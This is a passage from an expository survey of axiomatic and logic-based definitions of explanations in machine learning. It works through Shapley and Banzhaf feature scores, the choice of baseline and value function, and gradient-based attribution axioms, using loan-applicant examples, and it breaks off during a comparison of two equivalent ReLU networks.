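# Axiomatic and Logical Definitions of Explanation in Machine Learning

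## What it means to define an explanation formally

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning research that tries to make the predictions of trained models understandable to people. Such models help decide who gets a loan, a university place or a job interview, and applicants, developers and regulators often want to know why a model made a particular prediction. Most XAI methods began as procedures that someone devised and ran on some examples to see the results. In a smaller body of work since the 2010s, researchers first state mathematical conditions that an explanation must meet, then ask which procedures, if any, meet them. Some of these conditions concern numerical scores that measure how much each input contributed to a prediction. Others use logic to identify the inputs that guarantee a prediction, or whose change could alter it.

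### Models, instances and baselines

In this literature, a model is a function that takes the values of a fixed list of features, such as income and debt, and returns a prediction. The letter f usually stands for a model that returns a number, and κ (the Greek kappa) for one that returns a class, such as "approved" or "refused". The definition does not cover how the model computes its prediction. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, gives the example of a classifier that takes the results of three yes-or-no medical tests, computes the probability that a patient is pregnant, and answers "yes" if the probability is at least 0.90. A small decision graph with no probabilities in it gives the same answer for all eight possible combinations of test results, so Darwiche treats the two as the same classifier.

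All the possible inputs together make up the feature space. The particular input whose prediction someone wants explained is the instance. An explainer is then a function too: it takes a model and an instance and returns an explanation, which is how *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* (2026) defines an explanation technique. (Some explainers take the model alone and describe how it treats a whole class.)

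Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants by f = 2 × income − debt, where annual income and debt are in thousands of dollars, and ignores a third feature, years at the current address. κ returns "approved" when f is at least 60. Alice, the loan applicant in Amgoud and Cooper's *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), earns 20 thousand dollars a year. If she also owes 10 thousand dollars, her score is 30 and the bank refuses her.

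An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, meant to measure how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Contribution only makes sense relative to a point of comparison, called the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify the baseline by analogy with blame, which people assign by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. Their baseline for a network that recognises objects in photographs is an all-black image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common choices, including an all-zero input, the population average, a random sample from the training data and a blurred copy of the image. The choice matters a good deal, as Alice's case shows.

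| Feature | Alice's value | Score against an average applicant (income 40, debt 5) | Score against a debt-free applicant on Alice's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 20 | −40 | 0 |
| Debt (thousands) | 10 | −5 | −10 |
| Years at address | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | −45 | −10 |

In both columns, the scores add up to Alice's points minus the baseline's points, a property called completeness. But the first column attributes nearly all of this difference to her income and the second attributes all of it to her debt, although Alice and the model are the same in both.

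This model only adds and subtracts, so dividing the credit is easy once the baseline is fixed. It is harder when features interact. If the bank gave 20 extra points to applicants with both a permanent job and a guarantor, and nothing for either alone, an applicant with both would score 20 points above a baseline with neither, and arithmetic alone would not determine how to split the 20. Much of the theory of attribution is about how to make that split. SHAP, the best-known method, uses a rule from game theory, while Integrated Gradients adds up the model's rate of change along a line from the baseline to the instance.

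The other kind of output is a set of features without numbers. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, calls this explanation by feature selection, as opposed to feature attribution. (Statisticians use "feature selection" to mean choosing which variables to train a model on.) For Alice the set is {income}. With an income of 20 she would have at most 40 points even if she owed nothing, so her income guarantees the refusal whatever the other values are. Her debt does not guarantee it, since someone with the same debt and an income of 50 gets the loan. A set that guarantees the prediction and has no unnecessary features is an abductive explanation. An explanation can also identify which features would have to change for the prediction to change. For Alice this is also income, since at 35 thousand, the figure in Amgoud and Cooper's example, she reaches exactly 60 points.

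The last column of the table gave income a score of zero, yet income alone guarantees the refusal. These results are consistent because they answer different questions: why Alice has fewer points than a debt-free person on the same pay (the score), and what made approval impossible (the set). A reader given either answer without its question could easily misinterpret it.

### The logic that the definitions use

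Definitions of the second kind need a little notation. The sign ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" (including the case where both hold), ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then". Two further signs say how many inputs a statement covers: ∀ is "for all" and ∃ is "there exists". That Alice's income guarantees her refusal becomes

∀x: (income of x = 20) → (κ(x) = refused),

where x ranges over the whole feature space. That her debt does not guarantee it becomes

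∃x: (debt of x = 10) ∧ (κ(x) = approved).

Denying a "for all" statement is equivalent to asserting a "there exists" statement. For example, the statement "every applicant with a debt of 10 is refused" is false exactly when some applicant with a debt of 10 is approved. Much of the later theory uses this equivalence.

A statement α entails a statement β, written α ⊨ β, if every input that makes α true also makes β true. For this bank, "income is 20" entails "refused". "Income is 20 and debt is 10" also entails it, but is a stronger condition than necessary. Finding a good logical explanation is largely a matter of finding the weakest condition that still entails the decision. Darwiche's tutorial uses "model" as logicians do, to mean any assignment of values that makes a formula true, rather than a trained model.

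"For all" covers every combination of values, including ones that no applicant could have, such as an age of 20 and 30 years at the same address. *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2022) explicitly assumes that every combination is a reasonable case. Where this assumption is false, the guarantee is stricter than necessary, and the explanation may have to name more features than it otherwise would.

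### Explanations that merely looked right

The formal work was a reaction to undefined terms. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers often called models interpretable without defining the word. Lipton reasoned that either everyone agreed on the meaning but no one had managed to write it down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims only looked scientific. The literature suggested the second, since researchers wanted interpretability for trust, causal insight, fairness and many other aims, which sometimes conflicted. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) found that evaluation relied largely on "you'll know it when you see it". Researchers either showed that a system was useful in some application and inferred that it must be interpretable, or declared a class of models interpretable and then optimised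 within that class.

The words have not settled since. In 2017 a House of Lords inquiry into AI, which *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) quotes, noted that its expert witnesses used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" in varying ways and sometimes interchangeably. When the interviewers for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) put the question to 15 people from industry and academia, 7 regarded interpretability and explainability as the same thing. Practice has moved somewhat further. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, found that 58% of the papers it covered evaluated their methods quantitatively, but that 33% offered only anecdotes, typically a handful of examples that look sensible. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer fixed questions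 about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method and 11% contained any formal definition of what the explanation was supposed to achieve. (The authors checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are approximate.)

*Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022) uses an invented example to show why looking right is a poor test of an explanation. A bank refuses Clive a loan, and its software gives as the reasons his age range, 30 to 45, and his income range, 50 to 70 thousand. The same bank approves his friend Bessie's loan for exactly the same reasons. Each explanation looks plausible on its own, but the stated facts are compatible with both decisions and so entail neither. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that earlier studies of popular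 explainers found the same situation with a frequency of up to 99.7% for some datasets and models.

### The case for axioms

Sundararajan and his co-authors looked for a better test of attributions, but rejected all those they considered. In one common test, the experimenter randomly changes the pixels that an attribution ranks highest and measures how far the model's score falls. A good attribution should produce a large fall, but the altered picture may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Another test draws a box around the object in a photograph and counts how much of the attribution lies inside. This penalises an attribution for pointing to the background even when the network does use it, for example when it recognises a butterfly partly by the leaf underneath.

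It can be hard to tell a bad explanation from a good explanation of a bad model. Suppose that an explainer gives a loan applicant's postcode a large score. If the model relies on postcodes, the model is bad but the explanation is good; if the model ignores them, the explanation is bad. An observer who knows only that postcodes should not matter will rate the explanation poorly in both cases. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they turned to axioms because no empirical test they could think of distinguished errors in the model from errors in the attribution method, or either from the side effects of altering the data.

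An axiom is a property that every acceptable explainer must have. Examples include sensitivity (if the instance and the baseline differ in one feature and the predictions differ, that feature gets a nonzero score) and implementation invariance (two models that compute the same function get the same attributions). Researchers can check such properties mathematically for every model at once, without first knowing which explanation of a given prediction is correct. Sarpong and Commey add that axioms help to locate disagreements. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ranking of features and 0 no relation. They consider it usually unproductive to ask which method is correct, and more useful to ask which axioms to keep.

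*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) grants that axioms such as sensitivity are meaningful sanity checks but denies that they define a correct or useful explanation. In one of its examples, a disease is associated with high blood pressure but has no connection with age. Because blood pressure normally varies with age, a good model corrects the reading for age. Two patients with the same reading but different ages then get different predictions, and if one patient is the baseline for the other, sensitivity requires a nonzero score for age. The score correctly reflects the model's dependence on age, but a doctor who sees it may well wrongly conclude that age is connected with the disease. The paper concludes that researchers should state formally which question a method is meant to answer, and that for many practical purposes this statement must refer to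 the data as well as the model.

### What proofs can settle, and what they leave to other evidence

Some theorems show that only one method satisfies a given list of axioms. Amgoud and Ben-Naim prove that, among explainers of whole classes, exactly one satisfies four of their axioms together. It returns every minimal set of feature values sufficient for the class. Such a result is useful because people who disagree about an explainer's outputs can debate the axioms instead, but it does not establish whether the axioms describe what a refused applicant needs.

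There may also be no explanation that meets every requirement on the list. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) studies the requirement that some part of the input should guarantee the prediction. This is always possible with a fixed list of features, because in the worst case the explanation can name all of them. It is not always possible with text, because a longer input can contain the whole of a shorter one and have a different label. For example, a review that reads "great" is positive, but one that reads "not great" is negative, so the word "great" doesn't guarantee a positive label. Nine of the ten datasets of molecules, proteins, peptides and texts examined in the paper contain such conflicts. A designer can use such a proof to decide when to stop looking for a better algorithm and weaken the requirement.

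Other proofs concern whether an explanation lets its recipient answer any question about the model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the functions that the bank might be using. Alice's refusal rules out some of them. The explanation is informative only if it further limits how the model could treat other applicants. By this standard, SHAP scores are uninformative if the model may be a decision tree of any depth, but become informative if Alice knows that the tree is shallow. A score can therefore satisfy all its axioms without giving Alice any information about what would happen if she earned a little more.

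All these proofs concern functions and definitions, and Moshkovitz and colleagues distinguish a guarantee that a property holds from evidence that the explanation is useful to anyone. Other kinds of evidence are also necessary. A counterexample, a single small model on which a method misleads, is enough to refute a claim about all models, but it does not show how often the problem occurs. Computational experiments on trained models measure that frequency. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) used logic to check the outputs of three popular explainers, SHAP, LIME and Anchor, and found that on most datasets none of them was correct every time.

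Surveys and interviews can show what people want from explanations and how they use them, but they are weak evidence of whether the explanations work. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners who answered the survey by Moshkovitz and her co-authors, about three quarters said that explanation methods had helped them significantly or moderately, but 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Only an experiment can show whether people do something better with an explanation than without it. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought the strongest kind was a trial with experts doing their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. They also suggested cheaper experiments in which lay people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. Such experiments are rare. Of the conference papers that Moshkovitz and her co-authors analysed, 11% included user studies. *Fewer Than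 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched a much wider literature and found evidence from a human evaluation in 0.7% of papers, though its keyword search may have missed some.

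## Theorems about Shapley values as feature scores

The bank gives a 20-point bonus to applicants who have both a permanent job and a guarantor. Dividing that bonus between the two features is a small case of a problem that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved in 1953. In Shapley's problem, every possible team of players would earn a known amount, and the players all join one team and must divide what it earns. Researchers later replaced the players with features and the earnings with the prediction. The algebra stays the same, but it is much less clear what a "team" of features earns.

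### Four axioms and a formula

Let N be the set of players and n their number. A game is a function v that assigns a number to every subset S of N (a coalition), with v(∅) = 0 for the coalition with nobody in it. The task is to find shares φ₁, …, φₙ that meet four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N). For feature scores, this is completeness.
- Symmetry: if two players would add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, their shares are equal.
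- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if v and w are games with the same players, a player's share in the game v + w is the sum of that player's shares in v and in w.

One formula meets all four:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S without player i. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S, that is, what i adds by joining. The fraction is easiest to understand by imagining that the players arrive one at a time in random order and that each receives whatever the arrival adds. It is the proportion of the n! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, accordingly described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In the bank's case there are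 only two orders. Whichever of the job and the guarantor comes second adds 20 points, so each gets 10 on average.

The list of axioms has changed a little since Shapley's 1953 paper. Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) point out that the original had three axioms in *Shapley Revisited*, a study of how to divide responsibility for a database query's answer among the facts in the database. Shapley combined efficiency and dummy into one axiom and used a stronger symmetry condition about renaming the players. Bienvenu and her co-authors knew of no published proof for the modern list, so they adapted Shapley's.

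### Why no other division works

To prove this, let R be any non-empty set of players, and let u_R be the game in which a coalition earns 1 if it contains all of R and 0 otherwise. The bank's bonus is such a game, multiplied by 20. Players outside R add nothing, so they get zero by the dummy axiom. The members of R are interchangeable, so they get equal shares by symmetry, and those shares add up to 1 by efficiency. Each member therefore gets 1/|R|, or c/|R| if the prize is c instead of 1.

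Every game is a sum of simple games like these. Give each set R the number

c_R = v(R) − (the sum of c_Q over all smaller non-empty sets Q inside R),

which is what R earns as a group beyond what its parts already account for. It may be negative. Then v is the sum of all the games c_R × u_R, and by additivity a player's share in v is the sum of c_R/|R| over the sets R that contain the player. This leaves nothing to choose, and since the formula above meets the axioms, it must give the same shares. In the algebraic language of *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), the simple games form a basis for the space of all games.

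Additivity extends the result from simple games to all games. Without it, other rules can also be efficient and symmetric and give dummies nothing, such as dividing v(N) equally among the players who are not dummies. Applied to Alice and the average applicant, that rule would attribute −22.5 points to her income and −22.5 to her debt, although the bank's arithmetic gives −40 and −5. Additivity rules this out because the game is the sum of a game about income and a game about debt.

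Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, excluded such rules in another way. Young kept efficiency and symmetry but replaced the other two axioms with strong monotonicity: if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, the player's share must be at least as large. A share can therefore depend only on the player's own marginal contributions. The equal split breaks this condition. If the bank counted income three times instead of twice, Alice's debt would still lower her score by 5 points, but its share under the equal split would go from −22.5 to −32.5. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets all three conditions.

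### From players to features

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used Shapley values because of a fault in explainers that hide one feature at a time. Their example is the expression "1 OR 1", which is still certain to be true if either 1 is hidden. Such an explainer therefore gives both values a score of zero, as if neither affected the result.

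To avoid this, Štrumbelj and Kononenko considered every subset of features. They defined v(S) as the model's average output when the features in S keep the instance's values and the others take all their possible values equally often, minus the average output when no features are fixed. With no features fixed, "OR" is true in 3 cases out of 4. Once either value is known to be 1, it is always true, so v is 1/4 for each feature alone and for both together. c_R is then 1/4 for each single feature and −1/4 for the pair, since the second 1 is redundant. Dividing the −1/4 equally leaves each feature with 1/8. They started from this equal division of interactions and proved that it always yields the Shapley value.

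SHAP came seven years later. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that six existing methods all explain a prediction by a sum,

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. They proposed three properties for the scores. Local accuracy means that g equals the model's prediction when z describes the instance, which is completeness with φ₀ as the baseline prediction. Missingness means that a feature absent from the instance gets zero. Consistency is Young's monotonicity applied to models: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score must not fall. Their theorem states that only Shapley values have all three properties.

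The theorem is false as stated because Lundberg and Lee dropped the symmetry condition, thinking it followed from the others. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample with the model x₁ × x₂ × x₃, where every feature is 1 in the instance but almost always 0 elsewhere. Adding the features in the fixed order 1, 2, 3, instead of averaging over all orders, gives nearly all the credit to feature 3, because the product stays close to zero until that feature is added. These scores are locally accurate, since the successive contributions sum to the total, and consistent, since each score is the marginal contribution to one particular coalition. But the Shapley value of each feature is about 1/3. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, restores symmetry and gives the full proof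 that the original paper lacked. The correction has little practical effect, since SHAP does treat features symmetrically, but this is the theorem usually cited to justify SHAP, and the original paper has more than 29,000 citations.

Deep SHAP, a faster version for neural networks that Lundberg and Lee also proposed, has a different problem: its scores can depend on how the network computes the function. This happens because it applies the Shapley rule layer by layer instead of to the whole model. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example using the same product, with all the features 1 in the instance and 0 in the baseline. If the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first and then the result by x₃, the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The function is the same in both cases, so Deep SHAP violates implementation invariance as well as symmetry.

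### What a coalition of features is worth

Lundberg and Lee's theorem holds "for a given simplified input mapping", that is, after someone has decided what the model's output is when some features are absent. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the decision is not obvious. It amounts to choosing a value function, and three choices are common. In their formulas, x is the instance and x_S is its values for the features in S.

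- Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ], the average prediction over those inputs in the data that share the instance's values for S.
- Interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X′_rest) ], the average prediction when the features in S keep the instance's values and the rest come from a randomly drawn input X′, even if nobody has that combination.
- Single baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest), where the rest come from one fixed input x′.

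(Strictly, v(∅) should be zero. Subtracting v(∅) from every value achieves this without changing any marginal contribution.)

The conditional and interventional versions agree when the features are statistically independent, but Sarpong and Commey warn that otherwise they yield different Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional expectation, but suggest two assumptions to simplify the computation. Assuming independent features gives the interventional version, and also assuming a linear model gives the version with a single baseline, at the average input. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still describes the conditional version as the standard one, and treats computing it as a research problem because the conditional distributions are usually unknown.

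A model with two yes-or-no features is enough to show how much depends on this choice. It comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. The model returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0 it returns −1/2 if x₂ = 0 and 3/2 if x₂ = 1. The instance is (1, 1), with prediction 1. For two features the formula becomes

φ₁ = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({2}) ],

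and likewise for φ₂ with the features exchanged.

| Value function | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation, all four inputs equally likely | 3/4 | 1 | 5/4 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Single baseline (0, 0) | −1/2 | 1 | 3/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Single baseline (0, 1) | 3/2 | 1 | 3/2 | 1 | −1/2 | 0 |

In the top row, for example, v({2}) is the average of f(0, 1) = 3/2 and f(1, 1) = 1, which is 5/4. The score of x₁ is then ½ × ¼ + ½ × (−¼) = 0. The scores in every row satisfy all of Shapley's axioms and add up to the prediction minus v(∅), but the score of x₁ is zero, positive or negative depending on the row.

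With all inputs equally likely, each score in the top row, including the zero for x₁, is the mean of that feature's scores under the four possible single baselines. The baselines (1, 0) and (1, 1) give both features zero, and the other two give x₁ scores of 1/2 and −1/2, which cancel. Someone who saw only the final zero could not distinguish x₁ from a feature the model ignores, even though x₁ = 1 alone guarantees the prediction. Létoffé and colleagues offer this example as evidence that SHAP scores can mislead.

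In the top row, the conditional and interventional versions coincide because the features are independent. If the two features are instead always equal in the data, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) each occurring half the time, the conditional scores are both 3/8, because each feature determines the other. The interventional scores are then 1/4 and 1/2, and computing them requires the model's output at (0, 1), an input that never occurs.

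### When the axioms hold for the game but not for the model

Shapley's axioms are about the game v, while a user wants to know about the model f. Sundararajan and Najmi show that, under the conditional version, scores can satisfy an axiom for v but violate it for f. Their model is f = y², which does not use x. In their data, nearly all inputs have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, but one rare input has x = 5 and y = 5. The prediction for that input is 25, about 22.5 above the average. Since x = 5 occurs only together with y = 5, knowing either value is enough to know the prediction, and each feature gets a score of about 11.25. These scores satisfy the dummy axiom for v, because x contributes information in the game, but violate it for f, because the model ignores x.

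Whether this is a fault depends on the question the score is meant to answer. The score is a reasonable measure of how much knowing x would help someone guess the prediction. But an auditor checking that a model does not use the applicant's sex, for example, could wrongly conclude from the score that it does. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten features. The other seven had baseline scores of zero, but their conditional scores were not zero.

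The conditional version is also fragile when data are sparse. If none of the instance's values occurs elsewhere in the data, fixing any single feature leaves only the instance itself. Every non-empty coalition then has the same value, and all features get equal scores whatever the model is. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would produce this result for every patient. Averaging over similar patients instead of identical ones helps, but the scores then depend on how "similar" is defined.

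Sundararajan and Najmi recommend the single baseline and prove a uniqueness theorem for it that refers to the model directly. They need extra axioms, because infinitely many methods satisfy Shapley's four when features can take any numerical value. One is that the unit of measurement should not matter, so that a temperature gets the same score in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. The other is that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, the feature's score should not fall either when its value in the instance rises. (Replacing this last condition with a proportionality condition singles out Integrated Gradients.)

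The theorem takes the baseline as given. Sundararajan and Najmi see this as useful flexibility, since a refused applicant may want a baseline that shares their unchangeable features, such as age, so that only changeable features receive scores. They concede that users must do extra work to choose and interpret a baseline, and that sometimes no baseline is more compelling than another. In that case they suggest averaging over many baselines, which makes cancellation possible again.

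### Whether the axioms suit explanations

Completeness is partly a matter of definition, since dividing a prediction among the features means that the parts should add up to it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko also say that completeness makes scores easier to compare across instances and models. Bienvenu and colleagues are less convinced when the output is only yes or no. If "yes" counts as 1, the scores for a positive answer must sum to 1 however many facts support it. Adding one relevant fact to the database then changes the scores of all the others, which makes any single score hard to interpret.

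Symmetry is the least controversial axiom, but it too can hold for the game and fail for the model. Take f = x + y, where each feature is independently 1 or 2, and the instance (2, 2). If x is 2 for 90% of inputs and y is 2 for 10%, the SHAP scores are 0.1 for x and 0.9 for y. Sundararajan and Najmi count such cases as failures because the model treats x and y identically. One can also defend the scores because they compare the instance with a typical input, and only the value of y is unusual.

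The dummy axiom requires an ignored feature to get a score of zero, but a feature with a score of zero may still matter, as x₁ does in the two-feature model. For database queries, Bienvenu and her co-authors would strengthen the axiom so that every relevant fact gets a positive score.

Additivity is the hardest axiom to defend as a general requirement. Štrumbelj and Kononenko explained what the other three axioms mean for a prediction, but not this one. It makes sense for a model that is a sum or an average. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of many decision trees, so it is reasonable to expect its scores to be the averages of the trees' scores. (Sundararajan and Najmi report that conditional scores can fail additivity too, but their example removes from each game the feature that the model ignores. If both features stay in both games, the scores add up.) For database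 queries with yes-or-no answers, Bienvenu and her co-authors call the axiom "nonsensical". If two queries are both true, their outputs sum to 2, which no yes-or-no query can output. For such games, game theorists can replace additivity with the transfer axiom, under which the scores for "A or B" plus the scores for "A and B" equal the scores for A plus the scores for B. This restores uniqueness, but Bienvenu and her co-authors do not find the transfer axiom obviously desirable either.

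Even for numerical outputs, additivity depends on the scale. The same model may report a probability, its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) or a decision, and adding outputs on one scale is not equivalent to adding them on another. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that switching between these outputs can change the signs of the scores and even which feature is most important. In the bank example, Alice's scores also depend on the scale. Measured in points against the average applicant, they are −40 for income and −5 for debt. An applicant with Alice's income and the average debt has 35 points and is refused, while one with the average income and Alice's debt has 70 points and is approved. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, Alice's scores are therefore −1 for income and 0 for debt.

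However, rejecting additivity alone is not enough to avoid Shapley's formula, because Young's theorem shows that completeness, symmetry and monotonicity, when required for all games, imply additivity. Critics must therefore reject one of those three axioms or use a different game. Bienvenu and her co-authors use a different game, in which they score a fact by the number and size of the minimal sets of facts that make the answer true. They prove that every score of this kind is itself a Shapley value, for another value function.

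### Banzhaf scores

Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, gave up completeness instead. They think the score of a merged feature should equal the sum of the scores of its parts. For example, "isn't" in a film review should get the same total score whether the program that prepares the review for a language classifier keeps it whole or splits it into "is" and "n't". Shapley values do not have this property. In the model x₁ × x₂ × x₃, with every feature 1 in the instance and 0 in the baseline, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3. Merging x₂ and x₃ leaves two features with 1/2 each, so the merged feature gets 1/2 instead of 2/3.

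The Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory, does have the property. It averages a feature's marginal contributions over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions of the other features, without weighting them by size. In the same model, a feature makes a difference only when both of the others are present, which is one coalition in four, so each score is 1/4. After the merger, each of the two features makes a difference in one coalition out of two and scores 1/2, so the merged feature's score equals the sum of the two original scores, 1/4 + 1/4. But the three original scores add up to 3/4, while the prediction is 1 above the baseline.

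Patel and colleagues also score sets of features, because single scores can hide how features combine. The words "not" and "bad" may each make a review look negative, while "not bad" makes it look positive. For a pair, the Banzhaf interaction index averages

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

over all coalitions T of the other features. They prove that this index, extended to sets of any size, is the only one that satisfies four axioms: symmetry, the merging condition, a version of Young's monotonicity, and a condition that fixes the score of the full set of features. Monotonicity takes the place of additivity, which they consider less suitable for explaining models.

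In the two-feature model with baseline (0, 0), the interaction is 1 − 1 − 3/2 − 1/2 = −2. Changing x₁ alone raises the output by 3/2 and changing x₂ alone raises it by 2, but changing both raises it by only 3/2. The single scores of 1/2 and 1 do not show this. With two features, the single Banzhaf scores equal the Shapley values, so switching to Banzhaf scores does not remove the disagreement between the three rows of the table. The value function has to be chosen before choosing between Shapley and Banzhaf, and the second choice cannot settle the first.

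### Language models with random outputs

All these theorems assume that v(S) is a single fixed number. A language model normally chooses each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) examine which axioms still hold in this setting. Their features are parts of a prompt, such as words or sentences. They compute a coalition's value by running the model on only the parts in that coalition and measuring how similar the output is to the output for the full prompt. The baseline is an empty prompt, which is still a valid input. They compare four ways of computing scores and set additivity aside because nobody in this setting adds games together.

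| Method | Completeness | Symmetry | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley formula, new output at every use | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley formula, one stored output per coalition | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley formula within a sliding window of neighbouring parts | no | no | yes |
| Removing one part at a time | no | yes | yes |

Completeness can fail if the model is run again each time a coalition's value is needed. In the sum of all the scores, the value of each intermediate coalition appears with both a plus sign and a minus sign, and these terms cancel only if the values are equal. Values from separate runs generally differ, which leaves a remainder. The remainders average out over many repetitions, but the scores in a single explanation need not add up. Storing the first output for each coalition and reusing it solves the problem and saves computation.

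The two "yes" entries in the top row are conditional. Naudot and colleagues describe symmetry and dummy as guarantees of the form "if observed, then guaranteed". For dummy, a word gets a score of zero if adding it never changed the measured value. When outputs are random, the measured value will usually change a little even if the word has no effect on the model's probabilities, so the word may still get a small score. Storing outputs makes the scores consistent with one set of draws but does not remove this noise, so another run with an empty store can produce different scores.

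The sliding window is a compromise for long prompts, which have too many coalitions to evaluate. It computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring parts at a time, keeping the rest of the prompt in place, and averages each part's values over the windows that contain it. Two interchangeable words can get different scores because they fall into different windows. Removing one part at a time takes even less computation, but this method gave both halves of "1 OR 1" a score of zero. When two words have an effect only in combination, it makes the opposite error and attributes the whole effect to each.

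*Shapley in Context* (2026) applies single-baseline Shapley values to language models that process financial text, and takes its axioms from finance instead of game theory. Most of the axioms are monotonicity conditions, which let an analyst compare the importance of two features in one model, or of the same feature in two models. The paper shows that single-baseline Shapley values satisfy these axioms, and leaves richer patterns in financial language to later work.

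## Theorems about gradient-based feature scores

Shapley scores come from switching features between the instance's values and other values. Neural networks allow another approach, because their outputs usually change gradually as their inputs change. The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes and the other features stay fixed. The gradient lists these rates for all the features. The software that trains networks already computes gradients, so scores that use them take little computation, even for a photograph with thousands of pixels.

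In a linear model such as the bank's, the output changes at a constant rate with each feature (2 for income, −1 for debt), and practitioners often multiply that rate by the feature's value to see what drives a prediction. The obvious extension to neural networks multiplies each feature's value by the output's partial derivative with respect to that feature at the instance. Sundararajan and colleagues rejected this method and several more elaborate ones because each violates one of two axioms.

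### Sensitivity

Sensitivity (a) is the condition introduced earlier simply as sensitivity: a feature that alone accounts for a difference in predictions must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this test on a network with one input,

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

ReLU(z), a common component of neural networks, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network uses ReLU to produce an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The predictions for a baseline of x = 0 and an instance of x = 2 differ by 1. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient there is zero, and so is the score. The zero score correctly shows that a small change in x would not alter the output, but it misses the difference from the baseline.

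Sensitivity (b) is another name for the dummy axiom, applied to the model itself.

Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation also break sensitivity (a). Both methods trace the output back through the network layer by layer and discard negative signals when they reach a ReLU. In the network ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), for example, a rise in x₂ can lower the output to zero, but x₂ always gets a score of zero because its signal is negative.

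### Implementation invariance

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoid the problem of flat regions by replacing the slope at the instance with something like the average slope between the baseline and the instance, which Sundararajan and colleagues call a discrete gradient. They compute these slopes for each component of the network and combine them much as the chain rule combines ordinary derivatives. But the chain rule does not hold in general for discrete gradients, so the scores can depend on how the network divides the calculation into components. This violates implementation invariance, which requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same scores.

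Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two networks:

- f = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )
- g = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then both networks output 0, so f and g are the same function. The output is 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at the instance (3, 1).

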